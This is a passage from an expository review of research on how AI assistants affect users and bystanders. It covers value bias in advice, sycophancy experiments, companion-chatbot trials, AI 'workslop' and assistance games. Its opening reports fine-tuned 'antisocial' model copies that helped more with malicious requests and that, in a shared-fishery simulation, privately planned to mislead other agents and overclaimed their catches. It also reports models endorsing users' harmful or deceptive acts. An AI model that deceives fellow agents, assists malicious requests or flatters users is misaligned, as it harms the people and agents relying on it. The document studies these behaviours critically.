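Despite their suspicion, the antisocial copies helped more with malicious requests than the original model did. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help), they scored 0.27 on these requests, compared with 0.03 for the original. They scored slightly lower than the original on benign requests.

### The shared fishery

To study how language models behave in a group, Kumar and colleagues simulated a lake with 100 tons of fish and five agents, each run by a language model. Every month the agents choose their catches in private, see what the others took and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 double to 100 and the agents can fish indefinitely, but if each takes 20, they empty the lake in the first month.

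Five copies of the original model sustained the lake for the full twelve months in all five runs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one of the five with an antisocial copy, none of fifteen groups lasted the year, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent took an average of 23 tons in the first month. In every run, its private notes from that month contained a plan to mislead the others, and it later asked for more than it had promised in 82% of the cases that could be checked. With a prosocial replacement, fourteen of fifteen groups lasted the year.

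Kumar and colleagues did not put self-advancing copies in the fishery, but they instructed every agent, including the unaltered ones, to maximise its own long-term income. Taking 10 tons a month for a year yields 120 tons, six times what each agent would get if they split the whole lake equally in the first month. The original model's agents therefore had a selfish goal and still cooperated, because cooperating earned them more. This supports the table's distinction between self-interest and exploitation, since exploitation, rather than self-interest alone, ruined the lake.

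Using five prosocial copies was not enough either. These groups lasted the year in only six of fifteen runs, worse than the original model, and with OLMo all fifteen failed. Competence also matters. In one run, the antisocial agent proposed a limit of 15 tons each when the lake held 70 tons, and the others agreed, although their five catches would total 75 tons.

The results do not establish that a low opinion of users causes bad behaviour, because antisocial training also changed the copies' own character. These copies scored highest on tests for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and a model judge gave their answers to eight open questions 23 out of 100 for alignment. Copies trained on stories about misbehaving AI scored about 85. In the fishery, one agent used the documents' stock phrase "central regularity" in its private notes when describing the other fishermen as cheats.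 It may have been guarding against people like those in its documents, or it may have been imitating them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the antisocial documents to leave out most descriptions of how assistants behave, and the lake still collapsed. Accounts of people's motives were therefore enough to produce the effect, but the experiment can't show whether distrust or imitation caused it.

The four accounts are also more extreme than anything a real model would be trained on, since each presents a single motive as predominant. But mixing in other text does not remove the problem. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, copies of the model endorsed the hostile account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. Real web text also contains contrary reports. No human took part in any of the games.

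### Growth before connection

A model's assumptions about a user can influence its advice. In one request from the experiment, a woman asked whether she would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on an engine part. The original model described her as wanting emotional balance in the marriage. A prosocial copy described her as weighing fairness, and an antisocial copy described her as using the favour for leverage and retribution. Across 300 such requests, the original model's estimate that a user wanted validation correlated modestly (0.31) with how validating its reply was, accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

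Studies of advice mostly measure what models recommend, without measuring what they assume about users. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. More than half came from a forum for advice to women, nearly a third from one about careers, and the rest from forums about friendship and for advice to men. Each dilemma has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability, and grouped the 2,288 resulting values into four families: growth, achievement, security and connection. Connection covers care for others, loyalty and commitment. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one option in each dilemma, without explanation.

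Their measure is the "winning rate". For two values i and j, it is the share of dilemmas between them in which the model picks the option that stands for i:

Rᵢⱼ = (number of times the model picks i over j) / (number of dilemmas that set i against j)

A value's overall rate is the average of its three pairwise rates, so a rate of 0.5 means the value wins as often as it loses. Connection had the lowest overall rate in all three models, and the difference from each of the other values was statistically significant. Its rate was lower than growth's by 0.125 in GPT-4o, 0.159 in DeepSeek and 0.199 in Gemini.

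Each comparison has one winning value and one losing value, so the four overall win rates must average 50% and can be calculated from the gaps between them. All three models chose connection less than half the time, at about 43% for GPT-4o, 41% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemini. They chose growth about 56%, 56% and 58% of the time, respectively. The gap between growth and connection was widest in the friendship forum, at about 33 percentage points in each model.

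Chen and colleagues do not compare the models' choices with any human baseline, such as what the people who wrote the posts did, what commenters advised, or what a sample of readers would have picked. Good advice would not necessarily produce the neutral rate of 0.5. Suppose a hundred people ask a friendship forum whether to drop a friend, and in 65 cases the friend has lied to them or stolen from them. A sensible adviser who recommended dropping those 65 friends and keeping the other 35 would give connection a winning rate of 0.35. People rarely post about friendships that are going well, so the low rate may reflect the friendships more than the model.

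The labels also simplify the options by giving each only one value, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A person may move to a city both to find fulfilling work and to live near a sister, but if the label is "growth", choosing the move counts against connection. Two of the researchers checked 800 of the labels and accepted 92%, which is good agreement on what the main value was. The forced choice also rules out things a good adviser might do in a conversation, such as asking what the sister thinks or suggesting a trial month. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options, about 7.5% of the choices changed, which suggests that some of them were close to a toss-up.

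### Advice and national surveys

An audit by Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, does use people as a point of comparison, though indirectly. Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a hated degree course that the user's parents are paying for, and a manager's bad decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users from ten countries, sometimes in the local language and sometimes in English with the sentence "I am from India" or its equivalent. Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a survey score for the user's country:

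gap = average of the two judges' scores − country's score on a related survey item

The survey scores come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes, and Jeripity Venkata converted them to the same five-point scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. It was 1.85 for advice about a wife's career and 1.78 for advice about an arranged marriage.

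The models' advice varied with where users came from. Averaging Jeripity Venkata's reported scores gives about 3.0, the midpoint of the scale, for advice to Indian users and about 4.2 for advice to German and American users. There is a gap between the advice and the survey scores for India because those survey scores average only 2.2. The judges rated the replies to Indian users as balanced, so calling them "individualist advice" is misleading.

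Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models reproduce an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, while surveys show a fairly secular society that accepts divorce. That may be right, but advice to Japanese users still averaged about 3.7, which is on the individualist side. Japan's survey score is also 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap on those four can only be zero or negative. Jeripity Venkata found that the gap stays negative, at −0.48, without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but the other seven still include two of the four with maximum survey scores.

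Exact scores of 1.00 and 5.00 are suspicious. Jeripity Venkata explains them as national averages at the end of an item's response scale, but that would require almost everyone in a country to give the same extreme answer. The scores look more as if someone rescaled them so that the most extreme countries fell at 1 and 5. If so, the rescaling exaggerates differences between countries, and a one-point gap has no clear meaning. Anyone reusing these scores should first check the items against the survey's codebook.

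The items are also loose proxies for the dilemmas. The expected attitude to seeing a therapist is inferred from one question about religion, and the expected attitude to reporting a relative who is harming strangers from one about obedience. But a devout person may favour therapy, and someone who reports a relative may be acting for the strangers' sake, which is hardly individualism in the sense of self-interest.

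Workplace authority was the only topic with a clearly collectivist gap, at −0.26. In the dilemma, a user is sure that their manager is wrong, but objecting openly could seriously damage the user's career. The models tended to advise caution, and Jeripity Venkata suggests they learned this from professional writing such as guides for human resources departments. But the average reply scored about 3.1, close to the midpoint, and given the risk to the user's career, advising caution may protect the user's own interests, although the scale counts it as deference to the group.

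In most of the other dilemmas, the user says which way they lean. For example, the wife doesn't want to give up her career, and the person facing an arranged marriage feels no connection to the proposed partner. A model that tended to side with users would score as individualist on these questions, whatever it had learned about culture.

The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's. If their errors are independent, a standard formula puts the reliability of their average at 2 × 0.575 / (1 + 0.575), or about 0.73, which is adequate for comparing one large set of replies with another. It does not support the headline figure of +0.76, because two judges can rank replies similarly while both using the scale incorrectly. If both rated everything half a point too individualist, their correlation would be unchanged, but most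 of the +0.76 would come from that error. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the bias they are meant to measure and proposes adding native-speaking human raters. The judges' instructions also named the user's country, so a judge's stereotypes about that country could have affected its scores.

### Advice and an online community

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared models with people who had answered the same questions. The people were commenters on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where readers vote on replies. For 11,565 posts, van Nuenen set the highest-voted substantial comment beside advice from four inexpensive models: Mistral's Ministral 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek v3.2. Counts of words and phrases then measured how strongly each reply favoured leaving the relationship, how certain it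 sounded and how much it validated the writer's feelings.

The models recommended leaving much less often than the commenters did. Van Nuenen's "leave ratio", which compares phrases about leaving with phrases about staying, was 0.58 for the commenters and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. The models also prompted users more often to consider their partner's point of view. Commenters almost never did this, while Ministral did it 32 times as often and GPT-4.1-nano 10 times as often.

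This result is compatible with the finding that models put connection last, because the two studies compare models with different baselines. Suppose a model chooses leaving over staying in 56 of 100 posts and the top-voted commenters choose it in 80. The model leans against connection relative to an even split, but it recommends leaving less often than the commenters do. The formats also differ, since Chen and colleagues allowed only a choice between two options, while van Nuenen's models wrote open replies that could suggest talking first.

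Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as a standard of good advice. Users upvote certainty and bluntness, and he thinks the winning comments are probably more extreme than what friends or relatives would say. In one exchange, a man resents that he will pay most of the cost of buying a house with his girlfriend, and the top comment tells him to break up with her because she deserves someone better. Giving less extreme advice than this is hardly a defect in a model.

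The evidence on abuse is more serious. Van Nuenen identified 153 posts on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments favoured leaving, many of them about controlling partners, infidelity or threats to safety. The leave ratio of the top comments rose to 0.87, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. In one case from the wider set, a husband monitors his wife's phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter tells her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Concern for the other person is good in advice about a quarrel like Ana's, but it can be dangerous when that person is controlling the user.

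The models were cautious even when they recognized harm. On 891 posts, all four independently classified the problem as some kind of harm, yet their average leave ratio was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters, so uncertainty about the facts doesn't fully explain their caution. Van Nuenen calls this "recognition without authorization", meaning that the models identify the harm but hold back from telling the user to act on it. He suggests safety training as one cause. A test with 500 posts offers some support, since asking the models to write like a commenter on the forum closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, which shows that they could give such advice but did not do so by default.

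Word counts avoid the problem of one language model judging another, and two human coders mostly agreed with each other on the direction of the differences in 50 pairs of replies. But neither a word count nor the commenters' certainty can determine whether leaving was good advice for this woman. The commenters, like the models, are given only one side. Posts about controlling partners make up 28% of the high-agreement set but only 8% of all posts, and van Nuenen notes that commenters agree most readily when a post matches a familiar story.

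### When distance from an average is a fault

The therapist case shows why models should not aim to match survey scores. A user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor recommends therapy, and the family objects that people will find out. For a Nigerian user, the survey score in Jeripity Venkata's audit is 1.09, almost the lowest possible. A reply that matched this score would leave almost no gap between the advice and the survey, but it would presumably tell the user to obey the family and avoid therapy.

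A national average is also weak evidence about the person who is asking. A score of 3 could mean that everyone is moderate or that half the country is at 1 and half at 5. People who ask an assistant whether to refuse an arranged marriage are probably less content with the custom than their neighbours. Adjusting the advice to their nationality would then move it further from what they want and amount to the stereotyping that Jeripity Venkata objects to in the case of Japan.

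Local norms still matter to good advice because they affect the consequences of following it. Van Nuenen points out that telling someone to leave presupposes that they have their own money and somewhere to go. If a wife who keeps her job will lose her home and contact with her parents, an adviser who doesn't mention this has failed her, whatever the national average. The adviser should also find out whether she cares about her parents' opinion for its own sake. Whether a community's norms should bind a member who rejects them is a separate question that surveys can't settle.

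Scale is a better reason to pay attention to averages. When a person asks several friends for advice, the friends' different biases partly cancel out. If millions of people consult the same few models, a tilt of 56 to 44 towards growth pushes them all in the same direction. Even if each reply is defensible, together they could lead fewer people to stay near their families or keep difficult friends. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, which would require tracking what users actually do.

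Researchers could test the advice itself better in two ways. They could ask people in each country to answer the same dilemmas as if advising a friend, then have local raters compare these answers with the models' replies without knowing which is which. They could also change what the user wants, for example by rewriting the arranged marriage dilemma so that the user is inclined to accept the match and a friend urges refusal. If the model still stressed independence from the family, that would be evidence of an individualist bias. If it supported the marriage instead, the original result would mainly reflect the model's tendency to agree with the user.

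## Effects on users' relationships and on their colleagues

An assistant that sides with its user can affect someone who took no part in the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants approve of what users have done, then tested how that approval affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They call excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views and self-image "social sycophancy". An assistant can do this even while contradicting the user, as when Ana writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the assistant replies that she did what was right for her.

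### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues collected replies from eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, to 11,587 messages of three kinds. About 3,000 were general requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and in all of these the community had voted that they had. The remaining 6,560 described harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Another language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the action:

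endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + replies that explicitly do not endorse)

People answering the general requests endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users 49% more often than people do. The figure appears to be the average gap in percentage points across the three collections, since the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts on which the verdict had gone against the writer.

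The endorsement rate excludes replies that take no side, which were common. For the median model, it covers only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A rate of 47% therefore means about 670 endorsements, or a tenth of all the statements. That is still too many, but far fewer than half. An earlier version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the general finding also holds under broader measures that count implicit approval. Companies have since replaced many of the models, so the rates may not describe current assistants.

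Users may not notice the approval, because it rarely comes as a direct statement that they are right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's answer began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", and then described the deception as an attempt to understand the relationship.

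In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect on users but questions their method and interpretation, including the choice of human baseline. According to passages quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng doubts that highly rated online comments and expert answers represent ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic, which could put people off using it. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use one assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defend comparing the assistant with people who have no stake in the conflict, and report similar results with paid online workers as the judges. As they say, it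 remains an open question whether Ana's own friends would flatter her as much as an assistant does.

### A real conflict in a live conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas in which a Reddit community had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a live model. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to affirm the user or to one instructed not to. The affirming model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did.

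Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, affirming minus critical | Willingness to repair, affirming minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
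| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live study, participants' average rating of how right they felt was roughly 5.2 with the affirming model and 4.2 with the critical one. Their average willingness to repair the relationship was about 4.4 and 4.9, respectively. The smaller effects are unsurprising, because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a paragraph they have just read.

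The assignment was random, so the difference between the two models' effects is causal. But there was no neutral model, and Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the half-point gap in willingness to repair came from one model discouraging repair and how much from the other encouraging it. For example, if Ana would have scored 4.4 without consulting anything, the affirming model did not reduce willingness to repair and the critical one increased it.

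A lower score is also not always a mistake. A crowd had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had judged the conflicts in the live study. The earlier version of the paper explains that the recall prompts deliberately steered people towards ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The value of repair depends on the case, as with the controlling husband in van Nuenen's forum study.

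The ratings measure intentions, and Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see who apologised. Their closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number on a scale, but it is easier than sending one to a friend who may not accept it.

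### Why people preferred the affirming model

Participants in the live study rated the affirming model's answers 0.46 points higher in quality. They also trusted its competence and its integrity more, by a little over 0.4 points each, and their stated intention to return to it with a similar question was 0.61 points higher. Training a model on users' ratings would therefore reward affirming answers.

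In a later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming assistant got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the other 45% went to the neutral or challenging assistant. People who picked the affirming assistant tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

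Telling people that a reply comes from an AI, or warning them about it, seems to do little to reduce its influence. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed that a person had written it, yet the affirming reply influenced both groups about equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares three kinds of label with no label and reaches the conclusion in its title. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more affected by its approval, but this belief was not randomly assigned, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern.

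### Does the other person drop out of view?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming answers make users less likely to repair a relationship by keeping their attention on themselves. They found that the affirming model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. An assistant that never asks how Ben spent the week of the cancelled holiday makes it easy for Ana not to think about it.

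The explanation is plausible but untested, because the analysis was exploratory and the experimenters varied only whether the reply was approving. An affirming reply that leaves out Ben may reduce repair because of that omission, or simply because it tells Ana she was right. A direct test would give some people an affirming reply that also describes the other person's likely feelings.

An additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, provides some evidence against the explanation. It compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one after a single conversation about a conflict. The affirming assistant did not lead users to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. One possible reading that fits both experiments is that the critical model in the earlier study caused much of the difference by making people consider someone they had been ignoring.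 If so, removing flattery would not be enough to help Ben, and the assistant would have to bring him up.

Perry's *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of Science, defends the awkwardness that flattery removes. Cheng similarly worries in the Stanford article that people will lose the skills for uncomfortable conversations. Measuring such a loss takes longer than a single session.

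### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Affirmation is most likely to matter in such cases, so the results probably overstate its effect in an average conversation.

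People who used the affirming assistant reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not report spending less time with other people. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group. These differences are effects of affirmation compared with neutrality, and they don't show how using an assistant compares with not using one.

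Participants with the affirming assistant seem to have been less satisfied socially because other people compared less favourably with it. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. With the affirming assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, though participants did not feel less understood by other people. Statistically, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else may have caused both. Ana could see Ben as often as before and find him just as understanding, but enjoy their time together slightly less because the assistant is now nearly as understanding.

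A shorter experiment within the same project had similar results. After one conversation with the affirming assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the problem, and were more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough. These expectations concerned a conversation that had not taken place. In the three-week trial, affirmation had no detectable effect on mood or intellectual humility, so the trial does not support the stronger fear that regular flattery makes people generally conceited.

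### Warmth and companionship

Besides flattering users, an assistant can be made pleasant to talk to by acting as if it wants a relationship with them, for example by joking, claiming feelings and talking about itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model did this using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions, from cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

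At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0–100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this difference grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Early ratings therefore overstated how much people would enjoy a warm assistant later, and a developer who trained on them would make it warmer than users would want after a month.

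*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known earlier trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on the effects of voice and subject matter. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but less dependent.

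Participants in this trial who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. Someone whose flatmate moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier for the same reason. Fang and colleagues also weakened the randomised comparison between voice and text by adjusting for time spent, which the voices themselves had increased, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Average loneliness and socialising both fell over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for either change.

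People who use dedicated companion products may differ from volunteers in such trials. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people statistically accounted for part of the link. The order of events is clearer than in a single survey, but users chose for themselves whether to use companions, and 63% of the original group did not return. Any statistical correction for these dropouts depends on assumptions about why they left.

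Evidence from a randomised trial is less gloomy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect in either direction. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which companions reduced loneliness, particularly among people who already had a moderate social network, and in which rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI made people more confident about the real one.

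### What personalisation adds

The trials so far give little support to the idea that an assistant will displace Ana's friends more if it knows more about her. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier conversations did not make it more appealing, although users became more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool.

In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial focused on personalisation. For five days, 992 people talked to a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, including boundaries and how to mend a strained friendship. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's personality, habits and life events. For the third, it had no personal information.

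Personalisation had no detectable effect on how close users felt to the model, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, how intimate they found the conversations, or whether they regretted sharing information. Closeness grew over the five days in every group. In exploratory counts from the chat logs, personal disclosures increased faster with the model that remembered, although users didn't report being more open. This is one of the few places in this literature where observed behaviour and self-reports differ.

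Users of both personalised models were also less inclined to act on the advice after the first day. The model with a memory had no personal information stored at that point, so its instructions about how to personalise must explain the difference among its users. The gap narrowed in the questionnaire group over the following days.

After the study, users of the questionnaire-based model were 0.30 points more comfortable asking human experts for advice than users of the impersonal model were. The difference for asking friends was similar (0.25) but not statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers declined in the other two groups but not in the questionnaire group. They suggest that a model working from a file seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

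That explanation is speculative. The trial randomised no one to go without an assistant, so it cannot show whether the decline came from five days of AI advice or from five days spent thinking about difficult relationships. The same limitation applies to the finding that, by the end, participants in general found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot and to tell it intimate things. Being asked twice, with five chatbot conversations in between, may be enough to shift such answers a little.

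### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT. About 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

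Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social support and contact with more people in person, and its lead in time spent socialising grew from day to day. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change detectably. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

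These reports of what people did are stronger evidence than stated intentions, but they come from people who knew which group they were in. Someone who gives up an assistant for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, and so remember being more sociable than they were. Dropout rates also differed, with 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group failing to finish. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who rely on it most.

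The written answers suggest how a tool for routine tasks could affect loneliness. About 8% of the two-week group said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Others mentioned having more free time or being more attentive in conversation, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Asking a colleague for help is also an occasion to talk, which people can lose when they ask an assistant instead, even if they don't want it as a companion.

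### Work passed on to colleagues

At work, the more immediate problem may be having to deal with what a colleague's AI assistant has produced. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop", their word for poor AI-generated work that is passed on to someone else. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026) reports that 41% could recall a specific case that had affected their own work, and more than half admitted sending some.

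Recipients said each incident took an average of two hours to sort out. About half saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy. Fortune (2025) reports that about a third told teammates about an incident and that recipients became less likely to want to work with the sender again. If the 42% refers only to recipients, it is about 17% of everyone surveyed.

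The survey had no randomised comparison, and its question about trust partly produces the finding, because people who remember receiving bad work will usually think less of whoever sent it, with or without AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to give people equally poor work and vary only whether they believe a colleague wrote it or generated it with AI. The survey also records what people say they think of a colleague, not whether they later stopped sharing information or turned down joint projects. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has some interest in the problem looking large.

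BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 41% who had received such work, which gives about $9.2 million. The estimate also covers only the time that recipients remember losing and leaves out any time that senders saved.

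Even so, the survey gives a rough estimate of the time colleagues spend fixing the result, which a dashboard like Copilot's misses. If an assistant saves Ana an hour on a report and a colleague then spends two hours working out what it means, the team has lost an hour. If the colleague uses an assistant to rewrite the report, the dashboard may even count both uses as improvements. A clearer draft from Ana's assistant can also save her colleague time, but no measure of Ana's productivity would count that saving.

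Experiments on teams can capture effects in both directions if they measure the right outcomes. Zhao and colleagues cite *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment at Procter and Gamble, as an example of how AI might make human teams more effective. Better joint work on one assignment would benefit colleagues, but it would not show whether they keep consulting each other once each has an assistant. Finding that out requires following the same people for months. An employer who learns that one person with an assistant can do the work of two might give both people assistants or keep only one employee, with very different effects on colleagues.

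### Questions nobody else can read

People can benefit from a question asked by a colleague they never meet. When a programmer posts an error message on a public site and someone explains it, the answer remains available to everyone who has the same problem later. If the programmer asks an assistant instead, the solution usually stays in a private conversation. Denton and colleagues note that general knowledge often builds up in this way, as a by-product of people learning things for themselves. They also report speculation by researchers that people who get answers on demand will contribute less to shared resources.

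Activity on public question-and-answer sites has fallen since chat assistants became common, as this account predicts. The fall is a change in behaviour and not just in intentions, but its timing does not establish that assistants caused it, since such sites can lose users for other reasons. It is also hard to tell from a count of questions what has been lost. The hundredth copy of a beginner's question is almost no loss, and the volunteers who used to answer it may be relieved. But if nobody posts the first clear description of a new fault, everyone who runs into it afterwards is affected, possibly including users of assistants whose developers train on such sites.

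## Assistants that serve one person among others

In the studies of advice, what happened to Ben depended on what Ana did after the conversation. An assistant that acts for its user, by booking rooms, editing shared code or moving objects, can affect other people directly. Computer scientists have mostly studied this kind of help with one person and one machine, where the machine has to help the person reach a goal without knowing what the goal is.

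*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the standard mathematical version, called an assistance game. The person knows the reward function, which specifies how much each outcome is worth to them, and the machine has to maximise it without having seen it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, favours this design partly because a machine that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to hold back and to let them switch it off.

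A common simplification is goal inference. The assistant keeps a list of possible goals, raises the probability of those that fit the person's latest move, and helps with the likeliest. This works badly when the list is too long or omits the true goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a small grid where a simulated person started in the centre, with a block on each side that only the assistant could move. The person always reached the goal when the assistant had two candidate goals and one was correct. The success rate was 55% when neither candidate was correct, and 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the two stayed stuck.

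### Empowerment

Du and colleagues propose that the assistant make the person better able to reach any goal, instead of guessing which goal they have. A robot might clear a blocked hallway, for example, instead of carrying someone down it. They measure success by empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence which future states come about. On the same grid, an assistant that maximised empowerment freed the person in every trial. The person needed 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from the correct short list, so this help is more reliable but less direct.

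Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states:

E(s) = I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)
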